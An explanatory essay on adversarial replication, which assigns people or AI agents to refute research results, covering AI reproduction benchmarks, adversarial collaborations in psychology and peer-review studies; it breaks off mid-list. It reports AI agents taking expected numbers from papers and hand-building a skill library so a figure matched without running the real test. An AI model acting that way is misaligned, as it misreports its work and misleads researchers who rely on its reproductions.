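# Adversarial replication: assigning agents to refute a research result

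## Repeating a result versus trying to refute it

In adversarial replication, a separate person or AI agent is assigned to show that a research result is wrong. The result might be a measured number, a proof, or a claim that one method beats another. "Replication" usually means running a study again to see whether it gives the same answer, and scientists have long checked each other's work this way. In the adversarial version, the checker succeeds by finding a fault.

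The producer is the person or agent that made the result. The refuter is a different person or agent assigned to show that the result does not hold. Refuters make mistakes too, so an adjudicator decides whether an objection stands. The adjudicator can be a person, an AI model, or a program that runs a test and prints the outcome. AI agents (language models that write code, run it and operate other software over many steps) can fill any of these roles.

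Regeneration means reproducing a result by rerunning or rebuilding the original work, with no instruction to find fault. A refutation is a specific, checkable reason why the result does not hold, such as a counterexample, a bug that changes the number, or a test that the claim fails. "I doubt this would generalise" is too vague to be a refutation, and "I tried it and got something else" usually isn't one either, although it sounds more convincing.

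### An invented example: the leaked test

In an invented example, an AI agent looking for better ways to train a small language model adds a final phase of training on practice questions from public exam websites. It reports that accuracy on a standard test of 1,000 science questions rises from 70% to 78%. But 250 of the test questions appear on the same websites with their answers, and the model has memorised them. Researchers call it leakage when test answers get into the training data. The test score then no longer measures what the model can work out for itself.

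A second agent reruns the producer's code on the producer's data and gets 78%. It then tries two other random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and gets 77.6% and 78.3%. The result is solid in the sense that anyone who follows these steps will see it.

A third agent works from the written description without seeing the code. The description says to gather practice questions from public exam sites, train on them last, and score on the standard test. The agent writes its own program and collects its own questions, but it gets them from the same websites, and it also scores near 78%. Two checks now support the reported gain, even though the real gain is very small.

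Suppose a refuter gets the same files with the question "how could this be an artefact?" The refuter checks for leakage, a well-known cause of spurious accuracy gains, by searching the training data for test questions. It finds the 250 and scores both models on the other 750. The old model answers 525 correctly and the new one 530, a difference that chance could easily produce. The adjudicator can accept this refutation without an opinion about training methods, by running a script that counts the matching questions and recomputes the two scores.

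The refuter in this example need not be cleverer than the agent that rebuilt the work. Both could have found the overlap, but the rebuilding agent was finished once it had its number, so it had no reason to look. The refuter also had an easy case, because leakage is a well-known error. If the error had been subtler, a refuter with the same blind spots as the producer might have looked in the wrong place.

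### Errors that regeneration catches and errors it repeats

Regeneration is still worth doing. What it catches depends on how much of the original work the second attempt reuses.

| Way of regenerating | Errors it tends to expose | Errors it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code on the same data | Typing slips in the reported numbers; missing files or steps; a lucky run, if the random seed changes | Bugs in the code; leaked or faulty data; a wrong specification |
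| Rebuild from the written description, with the same data | Coding slips that are absent from the description; steps that the description leaves out | Leaked or faulty data; a wrong specification; an assumption that both attempts share |
| Repeat the study on new data | Flukes and faults peculiar to the old data | A measure that misses what the claim is about; an assumption built into the design |

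Social scientists tend to call work on the same data "reproduction" and work on new data "replication". *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) lists another kind of reproduction, which tests whether a result survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. This is closer to trying to refute the result, although the tester is trying defensible alternatives and may not be looking for one that overturns it.

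New data would have helped in the invented case. If the third agent had written 1,000 new test questions, the gain would have almost disappeared. But nobody would have known why, and the producer could have replied that the new questions were unusual.

Some results reproduce perfectly but are still unsound. *Beyond the Text* (2026) reports an audit of 96 code repositories that AI agents produced during research. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of them, but in eight of those 33 the code did not support what the agent had claimed about it. The audit also found seven cases of data or label leakage across all 96 repositories.

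Rerunning a study's analysis has become easy. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two coding agents the original code and data behind 54 papers, split into 221 tasks. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to report that. Without the published paper, both agents did so every time. When the researchers added the paper to the folder, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. These percentages are rough, since each agent ran the ten tasks only three times. Still, an agent that knows the expected result can report reproducing it without having done so.

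### AI agents that rebuild published findings

Kohler and colleagues hid the published results from their agents. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them. The study used 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers at the Institute for Replication had already classed as fully reproducible. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper, without the numerical results, and the researchers blanked out the results tables. An agent then received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write its own code to fill in the cells.

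The comparison with the published tables was mechanical, cell by cell. Across seven pairings of model and agent software, between 75% and 91% of the rebuilt regression coefficients (estimates of the size and direction of an effect) had the same sign as the originals. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68% of the signs. For the best pairing, more than 80% of the rebuilt coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, the usual 95% margin of error.

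The mismatches are more informative about regeneration than the matches. The largest share occurred because papers left out something the agent needed. One paper did not state which number in the data stood for the Democratic party, so one agent assumed 100 while another correctly assumed 200. Kohler and colleagues label such cases "original errors" but warn that the label does not mean the findings are wrong. A language model assigned the labels, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 they checked. The rebuilds were also noisy. When the same agent rebuilt the same paper more than once, 25% to 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors.

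Because all 48 papers had passed human checks, the study could not measure whether a rebuild would expose a bad one. Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, assembled a set that can. It contains 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already retested on new data, using criteria they fixed beforehand. Twenty claims met the criteria and 19 did not. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) gives the reason for the mixture: agents have to recognise a result that does not hold as well as reproduce one that does. (The Center, a US non-profit, leads the project.)

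The agent receives a paper and one claim. It must search for suitable new data, write a plan, run the analysis, and conclude whether a statistically significant effect appears in the same pattern as in the original. The benchmark supplies the data for the later stages, so a failed search does not affect them. GPT-5 found all the required sources for only three of the 19 studies whose data were on the web.

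GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human teams on 30 of the 39 claims, o3 on 26, GPT-4o on 24 and GPT-5-mini on 19. Answering "criteria met" every time would have scored 20. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores will soon be outdated, but the gap between executing an analysis and reaching the right verdict may last longer. GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 95 out of 100 for execution, yet GPT-5 got roughly a quarter of the verdicts wrong and o3 got a third wrong.

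Nguyen and colleagues show one way this happens. An agent was translating an analysis from the programming language R into Python, and its script crashed because it had never loaded the dataset. The agent guessed a file name and loaded the file with that name from the folder, but it was the wrong file. The script then ran without errors and reached a wrong conclusion. This kind of debugging stops when the error messages stop, so it didn't catch the wrong data.

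The AI developer Inherent trained its agent Faraday specifically to replicate research results. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes 310 tasks built from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed. It has an hour on a seventh of a graphics processor to run the experiment, at reduced scale if necessary, and draw the figure. Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a much larger coding agent. It outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the science tasks, which it had not.

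Another AI model grades each attempt on five criteria, including scientific integrity, whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes, how closely the new figure resembles the published one, and how well the attempt supports the paper's claim. An agent that honestly found a claim to be false would presumably lose marks on the last two. This is a sensible way to train a replicator on well-known papers, but it gives the agent the opposite incentive from a refuter's.

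Some of the competing agents' attempts show that an agent drawn towards the expected figure can produce a match without running the experiment. For example, one figure tests whether skills that an agent picks up while exploring a game carry over to new tasks. In the best Claude attempt, the agent wrote the library of skills by hand and included skills that solved the target tasks, so it didn't test whether learned skills carry over. Falck and colleagues picked their examples from the cases where Faraday's lead was largest, so the examples are weak evidence of how common this shortcut is.

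### When a regeneration fails

Faraday also failed to replicate some results, but Falck and colleagues do not claim that any of these failures point to a fundamental problem with the original work. In several of these cases, they were confident that the original researchers had worked rigorously and reported honestly.

This caution seems right, and it applies well beyond one agent. An attempt to repeat a result can fail because the agent made a mistake, an hour on part of a processor was too little, the paper omitted a detail, or the result is false. Any of these can produce a different number, so the number alone doesn't show which one happened. Suppose the third agent in the invented example had got 71% instead of 78%. It might have skipped the last training phase, or happened to use exam sites without the leaked questions. The lower number is a reason to investigate, but someone refutes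 the result only by finding the 250 shared questions and showing that the gain disappears without them.

Recall is the share of flawed results, or of flaws, that a refuter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of sound results that a refuter wrongly flags. Counting failed attempts to regenerate a result as refutations will quickly produce false positives. Even the best agent in the study by Kohler and colleagues got the opposite sign for about one coefficient in eleven, in papers whose published numbers human checkers had already reproduced.

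A refuter can easily achieve perfect recall or a perfect false-positive rate at the expense of the other. For example, it has full recall if it flags everything. *VeriLoop* (2026) reports both rates for an auditing system tested on 16 folders of research work, seven defective and nine clean. Automatic checks followed by an AI reviewer caught all seven defects and passed all nine clean folders. Under a stricter rule that blocked a folder for any numerical warning from the automatic checks, two of the nine clean folders failed, a false-positive rate of 22%. With so few folders, the percentages are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

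### Agents that build on their own results

A false result does more damage when the next experiment builds on it. In the invented example, the producer might conclude that exam questions add eight points and then add more of them. These bring in more leaked answers, and accuracy rises to 84%, which seems to confirm the first finding. Rerunning the whole chain of experiments would reproduce every number exactly without revealing the leak.

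*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes the same hazard in research agents generally, where one unsupported step can distort everything that follows. Adding a reviewer agent may not help, because it often works from the same record of evidence as the agent that wrote the report. The reviewer can then confirm that the report matches the record but miss an error in the record itself. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) raises the same concern about automated laboratories and argues for building in verification from the start, particularly once agents in one laboratory use results from another.

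The mix of skills in current agents makes this worse. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the output. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Results from such agents will mostly come with code that runs, which is what the simplest form of regeneration checks.

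Often an outsider cannot even repeat a result. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution records, which an outsider needs to reproduce a particular run. A refuter needs such materials at least as much, because nobody can search training data for leaked test questions unless the producer has shared that data.

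## Agreeing in advance what would refute a result

After almost any failed test, the producer can reply that the test was unusual, and scientists with rival theories can exchange such replies for decades. A few have tried to end these disputes by agreeing in advance on the test and what each outcome would mean. This is usually called adversarial collaboration. Unlike an assigned refuter, each participant has their own position to defend, but participants in these collaborations have thought the most about how to set a refutation criterion in advance.

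### The protocol

The best-known set of instructions comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Daniel Kahneman drafted it, and the three psychologists revised it after their own attempt had gone less smoothly than they hoped. In paraphrase:

1. Instead of writing a critique or running a hostile experiment alone, a scientist proposes joint research to the rival. If the dispute runs deep, they ask a colleague whom both trust to act as arbiter. The arbiter coordinates the work, settles disagreements and collects the data.
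2. The rivals design a first study. Each tries to name results that would change their mind at least a little, and explains beforehand how they would interpret results that go against them. The arbiter keeps the record.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication of it.
4. They accept that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment.
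5. They commit to a joint paper. If they still disagree at the end, each side writes its own discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length limit.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side alone if the other stops cooperating.
7. Everyone works to deadlines, because delay breeds quarrels.
8. The arbiter has the deciding vote on where to publish, and warns editors that demands for major revisions could wreck the agreement.

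Step 2 contains the refutation criterion. Most researchers can say what they expect to find. Saying what they will conclude if they don't find it is harder but more useful, because they can otherwise decide later that the result was irrelevant. Step 4 allows second thoughts, but a scientist who thinks the test was unfair has to design a fairer one and gets only one try.

### Three disputes in psychology

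Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new. They corrected this in an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later, after the psychologist Edwin Locke told them about a collaboration he had mediated in the 1980s between Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Latham thought that people work about as hard towards a goal someone assigns them as towards one they help to set. Erez thought that helping to set a goal makes people more committed and improves their performance. Both had experimental support. They began by systematically reviewing each other's studies, according to *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from SIOP, the professional society of industrial psychologists.

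Latham, Erez and Locke published four jointly designed experiments in 1988. Much of the conflict came from how the experimenters had delivered the assigned goals. Latham's experimenters had given people a reason for the goal and encouraged them, while Erez's had told them little beyond the goal itself. When experimenters gave a reason, assigned goals did about as well as goals that people had helped to set. Rerunning either researcher's study from its own script would probably have reproduced that researcher's result, so reruns alone would have prolonged the dispute.

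The 2001 dispute was about a puzzle in which people read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that this "conjunction effect" occurs because Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" contributes to the effect when the question is about numbers of people. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" can when someone describes a guest list. On that reading, it is correct to give a larger number for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers".

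Hertwig and Kahneman found a phrase on which their predictions differed. They would ask how many of 100 people like Linda "are bank tellers and are feminists", a wording that is hard to read as "either group". Hertwig predicted that the effect would disappear, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Each participant judged only one of the competing descriptions, so the study compared the average answers of different groups.

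Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. In the first experiment, with about 108 students per group, the average estimate was 24.6 for "bank tellers", 39.9 for the version with "and", and 40.2 for the version with "and are". Kahneman had predicted this pattern. Both men had wrongly expected the phrase "who are" to remove the effect. But a second character, James, produced no effect with any phrase.

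Each participant had also estimated an unrelated item, such as how many of the 100 were high-school teachers. Hertwig used his extra experiment to remove these items. With about 96 students per group, "and" still produced the effect for Linda, but "and are" no longer did. The average estimate for "and are" was 21.8, against 21.4 for bank tellers. This astonished Kahneman, who used his own extra experiment to add five unrelated items and ask people to rank them all first. With about 40 students per group, the effect returned for both phrases.

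Nobody had foreseen that the unrelated items would matter so much. In an ordinary exchange of critiques, Hertwig could have blamed them for his failed prediction without testing that explanation. Here he had to test it, and it turned out to be partly right. He and Kahneman then agreed that the extra items lead people to compare, and that comparing makes the error more likely, but they disagreed about why. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect. Kahneman accepted that some conditions override judgement by resemblance, but he considered the ambiguity explanation ruled out in two of the three experiments, which Hertwig thought premature.

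Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) reported a close replication of the study with 1,032 people. FORRT's entry in an atlas of replications, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect appeared for Linda but not for James, and the replication did not support the ambiguity explanation.

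The dispute over income and happiness ended closer to agreement. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported, from a large US survey, that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau among 33,391 employed Americans, who had reported how they felt when prompted at random moments by a phone app. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data, with Mellers as the third author, and published the result in 2023. They suspected that both patterns could be real if the plateau existed only among unhappy people, and found that in roughly the least happy fifth, happiness did level off at about $100,000, while among happier people it kept rising with income.

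The joint paper acknowledged that Kahneman and Deaton had overstated the plateau because their questions barely distinguished happy people from very happy ones. It also explained why Killingsworth had missed the pattern among the unhappy. But the case is a weaker example of a criterion fixed in advance than the Linda experiments, because Killingsworth had already collected and published the data.

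### Testing two theories of consciousness

The largest of the four cases began in 2018. The Templeton World Charity Foundation had started a series of adversarial collaborations to narrow down the many theories of consciousness (Quanta Magazine, *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved*, 2023). The Cogitate Consortium tested two of the most prominent. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory (IIT) equates consciousness with the power of a network to influence itself as a unified whole, and its proponents expect to find that network mainly at the back of the brain.

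Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* after proponents of both theories had endorsed them. A chart showed which results would count for or against each theory. It used a separate colour for negative results that might only reflect the limits of the method, so nobody could later make that excuse for any other result.

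*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the outcome in *Nature*. The 256 participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes appear for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Functional MRI measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants, and magnetoencephalography recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Researchers with no commitment to either theory collected and analysed the data. They tuned the MRI and magnetoencephalography analyses on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

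Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears, because experience changes at both moments. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. A looser exploratory search found one electrode that did, but with the wrong timing. The main analysis detected the pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so the method could find it.

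IIT predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last for as long as a picture was shown. This happened at 25 of the 657 electrodes there. The theory passed under a lenient criterion, which required the pattern for only one feature of the picture. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, while people could still see the face. IIT also predicted sustained synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, but the planned analysis found only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than the theory required.

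Ferrante and colleagues explained what this meant for each theory under the agreed criteria, but left the overall verdict to readers. Each camp then gave its own interpretation. IIT's proponents wrote that the results supported their central claim about the back of the brain, but acknowledged that the synchrony prediction had failed.

The fiercest objections came from people who had not signed the agreement. According to The New York Times (2025), Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory, reviewed the paper for *Nature* in 2023 and argued that the team had not specified precisely enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau then helped write an open letter, with 124 signatories, that called IIT pseudoscience and disputed that the experiment had tested its fundamentals. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) later argued that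 IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. IIT's founder, Giulio Tononi, and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

These critics mostly accepted the measurements but questioned the link between the predictions and the theories. Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness. They tested where and when each theory expects brain activity because the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test, and they warned that theorists could revise those expectations and keep the core. The psychologist Joel Snyder told the Times that other theories could have generated the same predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) develops this point. If several theories share a prediction, its failure counts against all of them and cannot show which is best. The rivals had agreed on what the test would show,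 but other researchers had not committed to that agreement.

### What the agreement changes

A written agreement doesn't prevent anyone from redefining success. Workspace theorists can still explain away the missing burst, but readers can see that the written prediction included the burst and that its absence was supposed to count against the theory. The theorists therefore have to justify their explanation, even if nobody changes their mind.

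The more consistent benefit in these cases was that the rivals found out what they disagreed about. They disagreed about the experimenters' instructions in the goal-setting dispute, the unrelated items in the Linda problem, and the unhappy minority in the study of income. None of these was the best-known point of disagreement. The Cogitate results were less clear-cut, but they left each camp with a specific failure to explain.

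Researchers rarely give up their position completely. Mellers and colleagues say that they disagreed when they started and still disagreed when they finished. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the Times that the most one can hope for is that other people may change their minds. Lau, judging by recent discussions, doubted that the results had affected either theory. Seth's and Lau's remarks are weak evidence, and a poll of researchers before and after such a study would be useful.

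Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues argued in 2022 that the method should become a routine part of behavioural science. Registering an analysis plan limits what researchers can do with the data, but they still have great freedom to define and measure what they study in ways that favour their theory. A rival has a strong incentive to notice and object. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) makes a similar case, and blames entrenched positions on a system that rewards novelty and discourages scientists from publishing null results.

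*Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that projects like Cogitate take years and millions of dollars to test a few theories at a time, in a field with more than two dozen. Scientists also routinely revise theories in response to new evidence, so a failed prediction may not eliminate any of them. And it is unclear how to combine the results of several such projects.

Researchers have started on this last problem. The Intrepid consortium, which is testing IIT against other accounts of consciousness, has registered a statistical scheme for weighing all its predictions together (*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*). Some of the Cogitate rivals are still working together. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in mice and non-human primates (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and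 integrated information theories of consciousness*).

Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell themselves argued in 2009 that adversarial collaboration is easiest where people need it least, between respectful camps with testable theories and shared standards of evidence. Camps that despise each other and can't agree on what would count as evidence are unlikely to sign an agreement. Rivals who fell out at the design stage probably published no joint paper, so the four published cases may make the method look more successful than it is. And because either side can veto a test, the two sides may settle on one that poses little risk to either theory.

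### What an assigned refuter can borrow

The written criterion carries over easily to adversarial replication. Before the refuter starts work, the producer and refuter can agree on a test, a threshold and the meaning of each outcome, and an adjudicator can hold the record and the data. If the producer and refuter are both AI agents, a program can often apply the criterion. The limit on objections also carries over. A producer who objects to a test after losing it may propose one better test, which the adjudicator runs. The missing prefrontal burst was informative because there was evidence that the method could have detected it, and a replication can use the same check.

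Assigned refuters don't have the rivals' motives and knowledge. Kahneman had a reputation at stake and decades of experience with problems like Linda's. He took the design of his extra experiment from earlier work with Tversky, so he knew which conditions would bring the effect back. An assigned refuter has no rival theory to help it find where the producer's claim is weakest, and someone has to give it another motive, such as by paying for each error found.

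A refuter without a theory also risks less. Hertwig and Kahneman each made predictions that failed in public, whereas a refuter who only raises objections makes no prediction that could fail. Requiring the refuter to predict a number before the test, such as "the gain will be below two points on new questions", partly fixes this. The adjudicator can then check how accurate the refuter's predictions are over many results.

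A hired refuter's lack of a theory also has advantages. The refuter has nothing of its own to protect, so it has less reason to negotiate for a lenient test. It can be assigned to any result, while most results never attract a committed rival.

### A criterion for a machine-learning claim

In the invented example of the leaked test, the producer reported an 8-point gain from an extra training phase. Before the refuter begins, the two sides might sign the following agreement.

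| Part | Agreed text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The extra training phase raises accuracy on science questions that the model has never seen by at least 4 percentage points. |
| Comparison | The old recipe plus the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. Each recipe gets five training runs with new random seeds. |
| Test | 2,000 newly written questions. Both sides first approve the writers' instructions and 50 sample questions, which the test then leaves out. Neither side sees the other questions until all the models are final. |
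| Check on the test | A larger model that clearly beats the old recipe on other science tests must beat it here by at least 4 points. If it doesn't, the adjudicator orders new questions. |
| Refuted | The whole 95% confidence interval for the gain lies below 4 points. |
| Upheld | The whole interval lies at or above 4 points. |
| Undecided | The interval straddles 4 points. The adjudicator adds 2,000 questions, once, and reports whatever the result then is. |

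The confidence interval is the range of gains that fit the data, allowing for chance. Suppose that on about a fifth of the questions, only one of the two recipes gives the right answer. The margin of error is then roughly 1.96 × √(0.2 / 2,000), or 2 percentage points. Differences between training runs add little to this, since the reruns in the example varied by less than a point. So a measured gain below about 2 points refutes the claim, a gain above about 6 upholds it, and a gain in between means testing on the second batch of questions.

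Without the leaked questions, the producer's method gained about 0.7 points. If it gained the same amount on the new test, the interval would run from about −1.3 to 2.7, and the claim would fail. The producer could not then call the questions unusual, because it had approved the instructions and the samples.

The 4-point threshold matters more than any other entry in the table. If the producer had claimed only "an improvement", the same interval would have neither supported nor refuted the claim, because it includes both small gains and small losses. The threshold should be the smallest gain that would justify the extra training, and the two sides need to agree on it before they see the result. If a producer advertises 8 points but will defend only "more than zero", the refuter learns that the producer may doubt the advertised figure.

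No agreement can list every fault in advance. The two sides in the example might never have thought of leaked answers. So the agreement should let the refuter raise any fault and specify only that the adjudicator will correct it, measure the gain again, and apply the same threshold. If the refuter finds a real bug but the corrected gain is still 7 points, with an interval from 5 to 9, the producer should fix the bug, but the claim stands and the objection is a false refutation. The agreement should also specify how to judge analytic choices, since a refuter who may try many reasonable analyses can sometimes make the result fail by choosing among them.

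## What people find when they are paid or told to criticise

A written criterion defines what would count as a refutation, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for one. Peer reviewers have already examined most published results, and their record of finding errors is a baseline for judging critics who are paid or told to find fault.

### What ordinary reviewers miss

Sara Schroter and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, used seeded errors, which are mistakes planted deliberately, to measure how many errors peer reviewers catch. They took published reports of three randomised trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance), removed the authors' names, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. They invited 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed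 each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper.

Individual reviewers caught about 30% of the major errors. Journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper. If each major error has a 71% chance of getting past one reviewer, and reviewers miss errors independently, then 0.71³, or 36%, will get past all three. Real reviewers probably overlook the same subtle errors, so the true share is probably higher. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials.

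The figure is a little unfair to the reviewers. Someone who has found two fatal errors can recommend rejection and stop, since finding seven more would not change the advice. One fatal error is also enough to refute a claim. But a refuter who finds only 30% of fatal errors will often miss the one in a paper that has a single fatal error.

Schroter's team tested whether training would help. Reviewers who taught themselves from a package of materials found more errors and rejected more papers, but the improvement did not last, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. Reviewers who attended a workshop showed no such improvement. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, combined the results for both kinds of training with those of other trials and found no overall effect on the quality of reviewers' reports,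 although the margin of error was wide. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on a paper, with or without training. Perhaps they already knew how to find more errors but had little reason to spend longer looking.

### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Dewatripont and Tirole explain why a decision-maker might prefer two biased investigators to one impartial one.

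A manager has a new training method on trial and can adopt it everywhere, drop it, or let the trial continue. There may be evidence for adopting it and evidence for dropping it. Searching for either kind costs an investigator $12 in effort and succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the other search. If evidence turns up on only one side, the manager acts on it. If it turns up on both sides or neither, the trial continues. The manager pays a $60 fee only for an investigation that changes the decision.

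| One investigator's plan | Chance of earning the fee | Expected fee | Cost of searching | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search one side | 40% | $24.00 | $12 | $12.00 |
| Search both sides | 48% | $28.80 | $24 | $4.80 |

The second search doubles the cost but adds only eight percentage points to the chance of a fee, because in 16% of cases the investigator finds evidence on both sides and the discoveries cancel out. A sensible investigator therefore searches only one side. The manager would have to raise the fee to $150 to make the second search worthwhile, and would then expect to pay $72 for $24 of work.

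Suppose the manager hires two people and promises one $60 if the method is adopted and the other $60 if it is dropped. Each earns the fee if they find evidence and the other does not, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. Each person's expected fee is $14.40 and searching costs $12, so both search. The manager learns about both sides for an expected total of $28.80.

The contrast is sharper when evidence is easier to find. If each search succeeds 60% of the time, a lone investigator who searches both sides instead of one lowers the chance of a one-sided finding from 60% to 48%. No fee of this kind, however large, would make the second search worthwhile for that investigator, but $60 would still be enough to get both partisans to search.

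The argument depends mainly on the assumption that investigators can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Being able to hide evidence makes a lone investigator less trustworthy, because someone who finds evidence on both sides can hand over only one side's and still collect the fee. Searching both sides for a $60 fee then yields an expected profit of $14.40, since the second search may earn the fee if the first fails. The investigator does both searches but misleads the manager about the findings in 16% of cases. When two partisans investigate instead, each has a strong incentive to hand over the evidence the other would hide.

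The scheme would fail if partisans could forge evidence, because each could invent it without searching and the manager would learn nothing. In research, a list of test questions that also appear in the training data is hard to forge, since a script can check it, but a remark that the sample "may be unrepresentative" takes no effort to make. The argument therefore supports paying for refutations that an adjudicator can check, but not for criticism in general.

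The lone investigator's problem also depends on how the manager pays. If the manager could pay $35 for each piece of evidence, whichever side it favoured, one person would search both sides. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward the information itself, and still finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, presumably because people who want their side to win will do some of the work for that reason alone.

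A research result usually has one advocate already, its producer, so the theory better supports adding a refuter than replacing a neutral reviewer with one. It also assumes that both sides can search about equally well. If the producer worked for a month and the refuter has an hour, the refuter's failure to find evidence against the result means much less.

### Devil's advocates

A cheaper approach is to tell someone to disagree. That person is called a devil's advocate, after the official the Catholic Church used to appoint to argue against proposed saints. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of experiments on the practice, mostly laboratory studies of business decisions. Overall, people made better decisions when they received both an expert's recommendation and a devil's advocate's critique of it and its assumptions than when they received the recommendation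 alone.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one person sincerely disagreed with the majority with groups in which one person played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking in the rest of the group. They also saw signs that a devil's advocate can lead people to think of more support for what they already believe. If people know that the critic is acting, they can treat the objections as a formality and come away more confident.

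These findings are compatible because Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth compared it with sincere criticism. An assigned critic may well be better than no critic but worse than one who believes the criticism.

Neither line of research measured whether the critic finds real errors, which matters most for adversarial replication. Nemeth's team looked at the effect on the listeners' thinking. A refuter's sincerity makes no difference when the adjudicator can run the test. For example, the adjudicator can confirm that 250 questions leaked even if the refuter expected to find none. Sincerity matters more when the adjudicator has to weigh an argument, because they may discount objections from someone who would have objected to anything.

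Whether critics sincerely doubt a result probably also affects how they search for errors. Someone who really doubts it may keep looking until they have resolved the doubt, while someone told to argue against it can stop after raising five plausible objections, since these satisfy the assignment as well as one demonstrated bug. Critics assigned to refute a result should therefore be asked to demonstrate any error they claim, and be allowed to report that they found nothing and list where they looked.

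### A hired red team

The psychologist Daniël Lakens proposed in a 2020 column for *Nature* that researchers recruit their own critics before publishing. Military planners and technology companies call such critics a red team. Trial and Error's interview with one of the organisers of the experiment that followed traces the idea to those two sources and to the frustration all the organisers had felt in giving and receiving criticism.

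*The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes how Nicholas Coles and three colleagues volunteered a manuscript they were ready to submit to a journal. Twenty-two people applied to criticise it, and the organisers drew five at random, one each for the psychology of emotion, research design, statistics and the reproducibility of the code, plus a "wildcard". Each received $200 and had three weeks with the manuscript, materials, data and code. The organisers also promised to donate $100 to charity for each major problem that might invalidate a conclusion, $20 for each minor problem with reproducing the computations, and $10 for each other minor problem.

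The team submitted 107 reports. Ruben Arslan, a psychologist who acted as the neutral arbiter, read them and the authors' replies, and counted 18 distinct critical issues. Five were major:

- two previously unknown limitations of a key manipulation, meaning something the experimenters did to participants to produce an effect
- faults in the design and description of the power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs
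- a statistical test reported incorrectly in the supplement
- missing information about the sample

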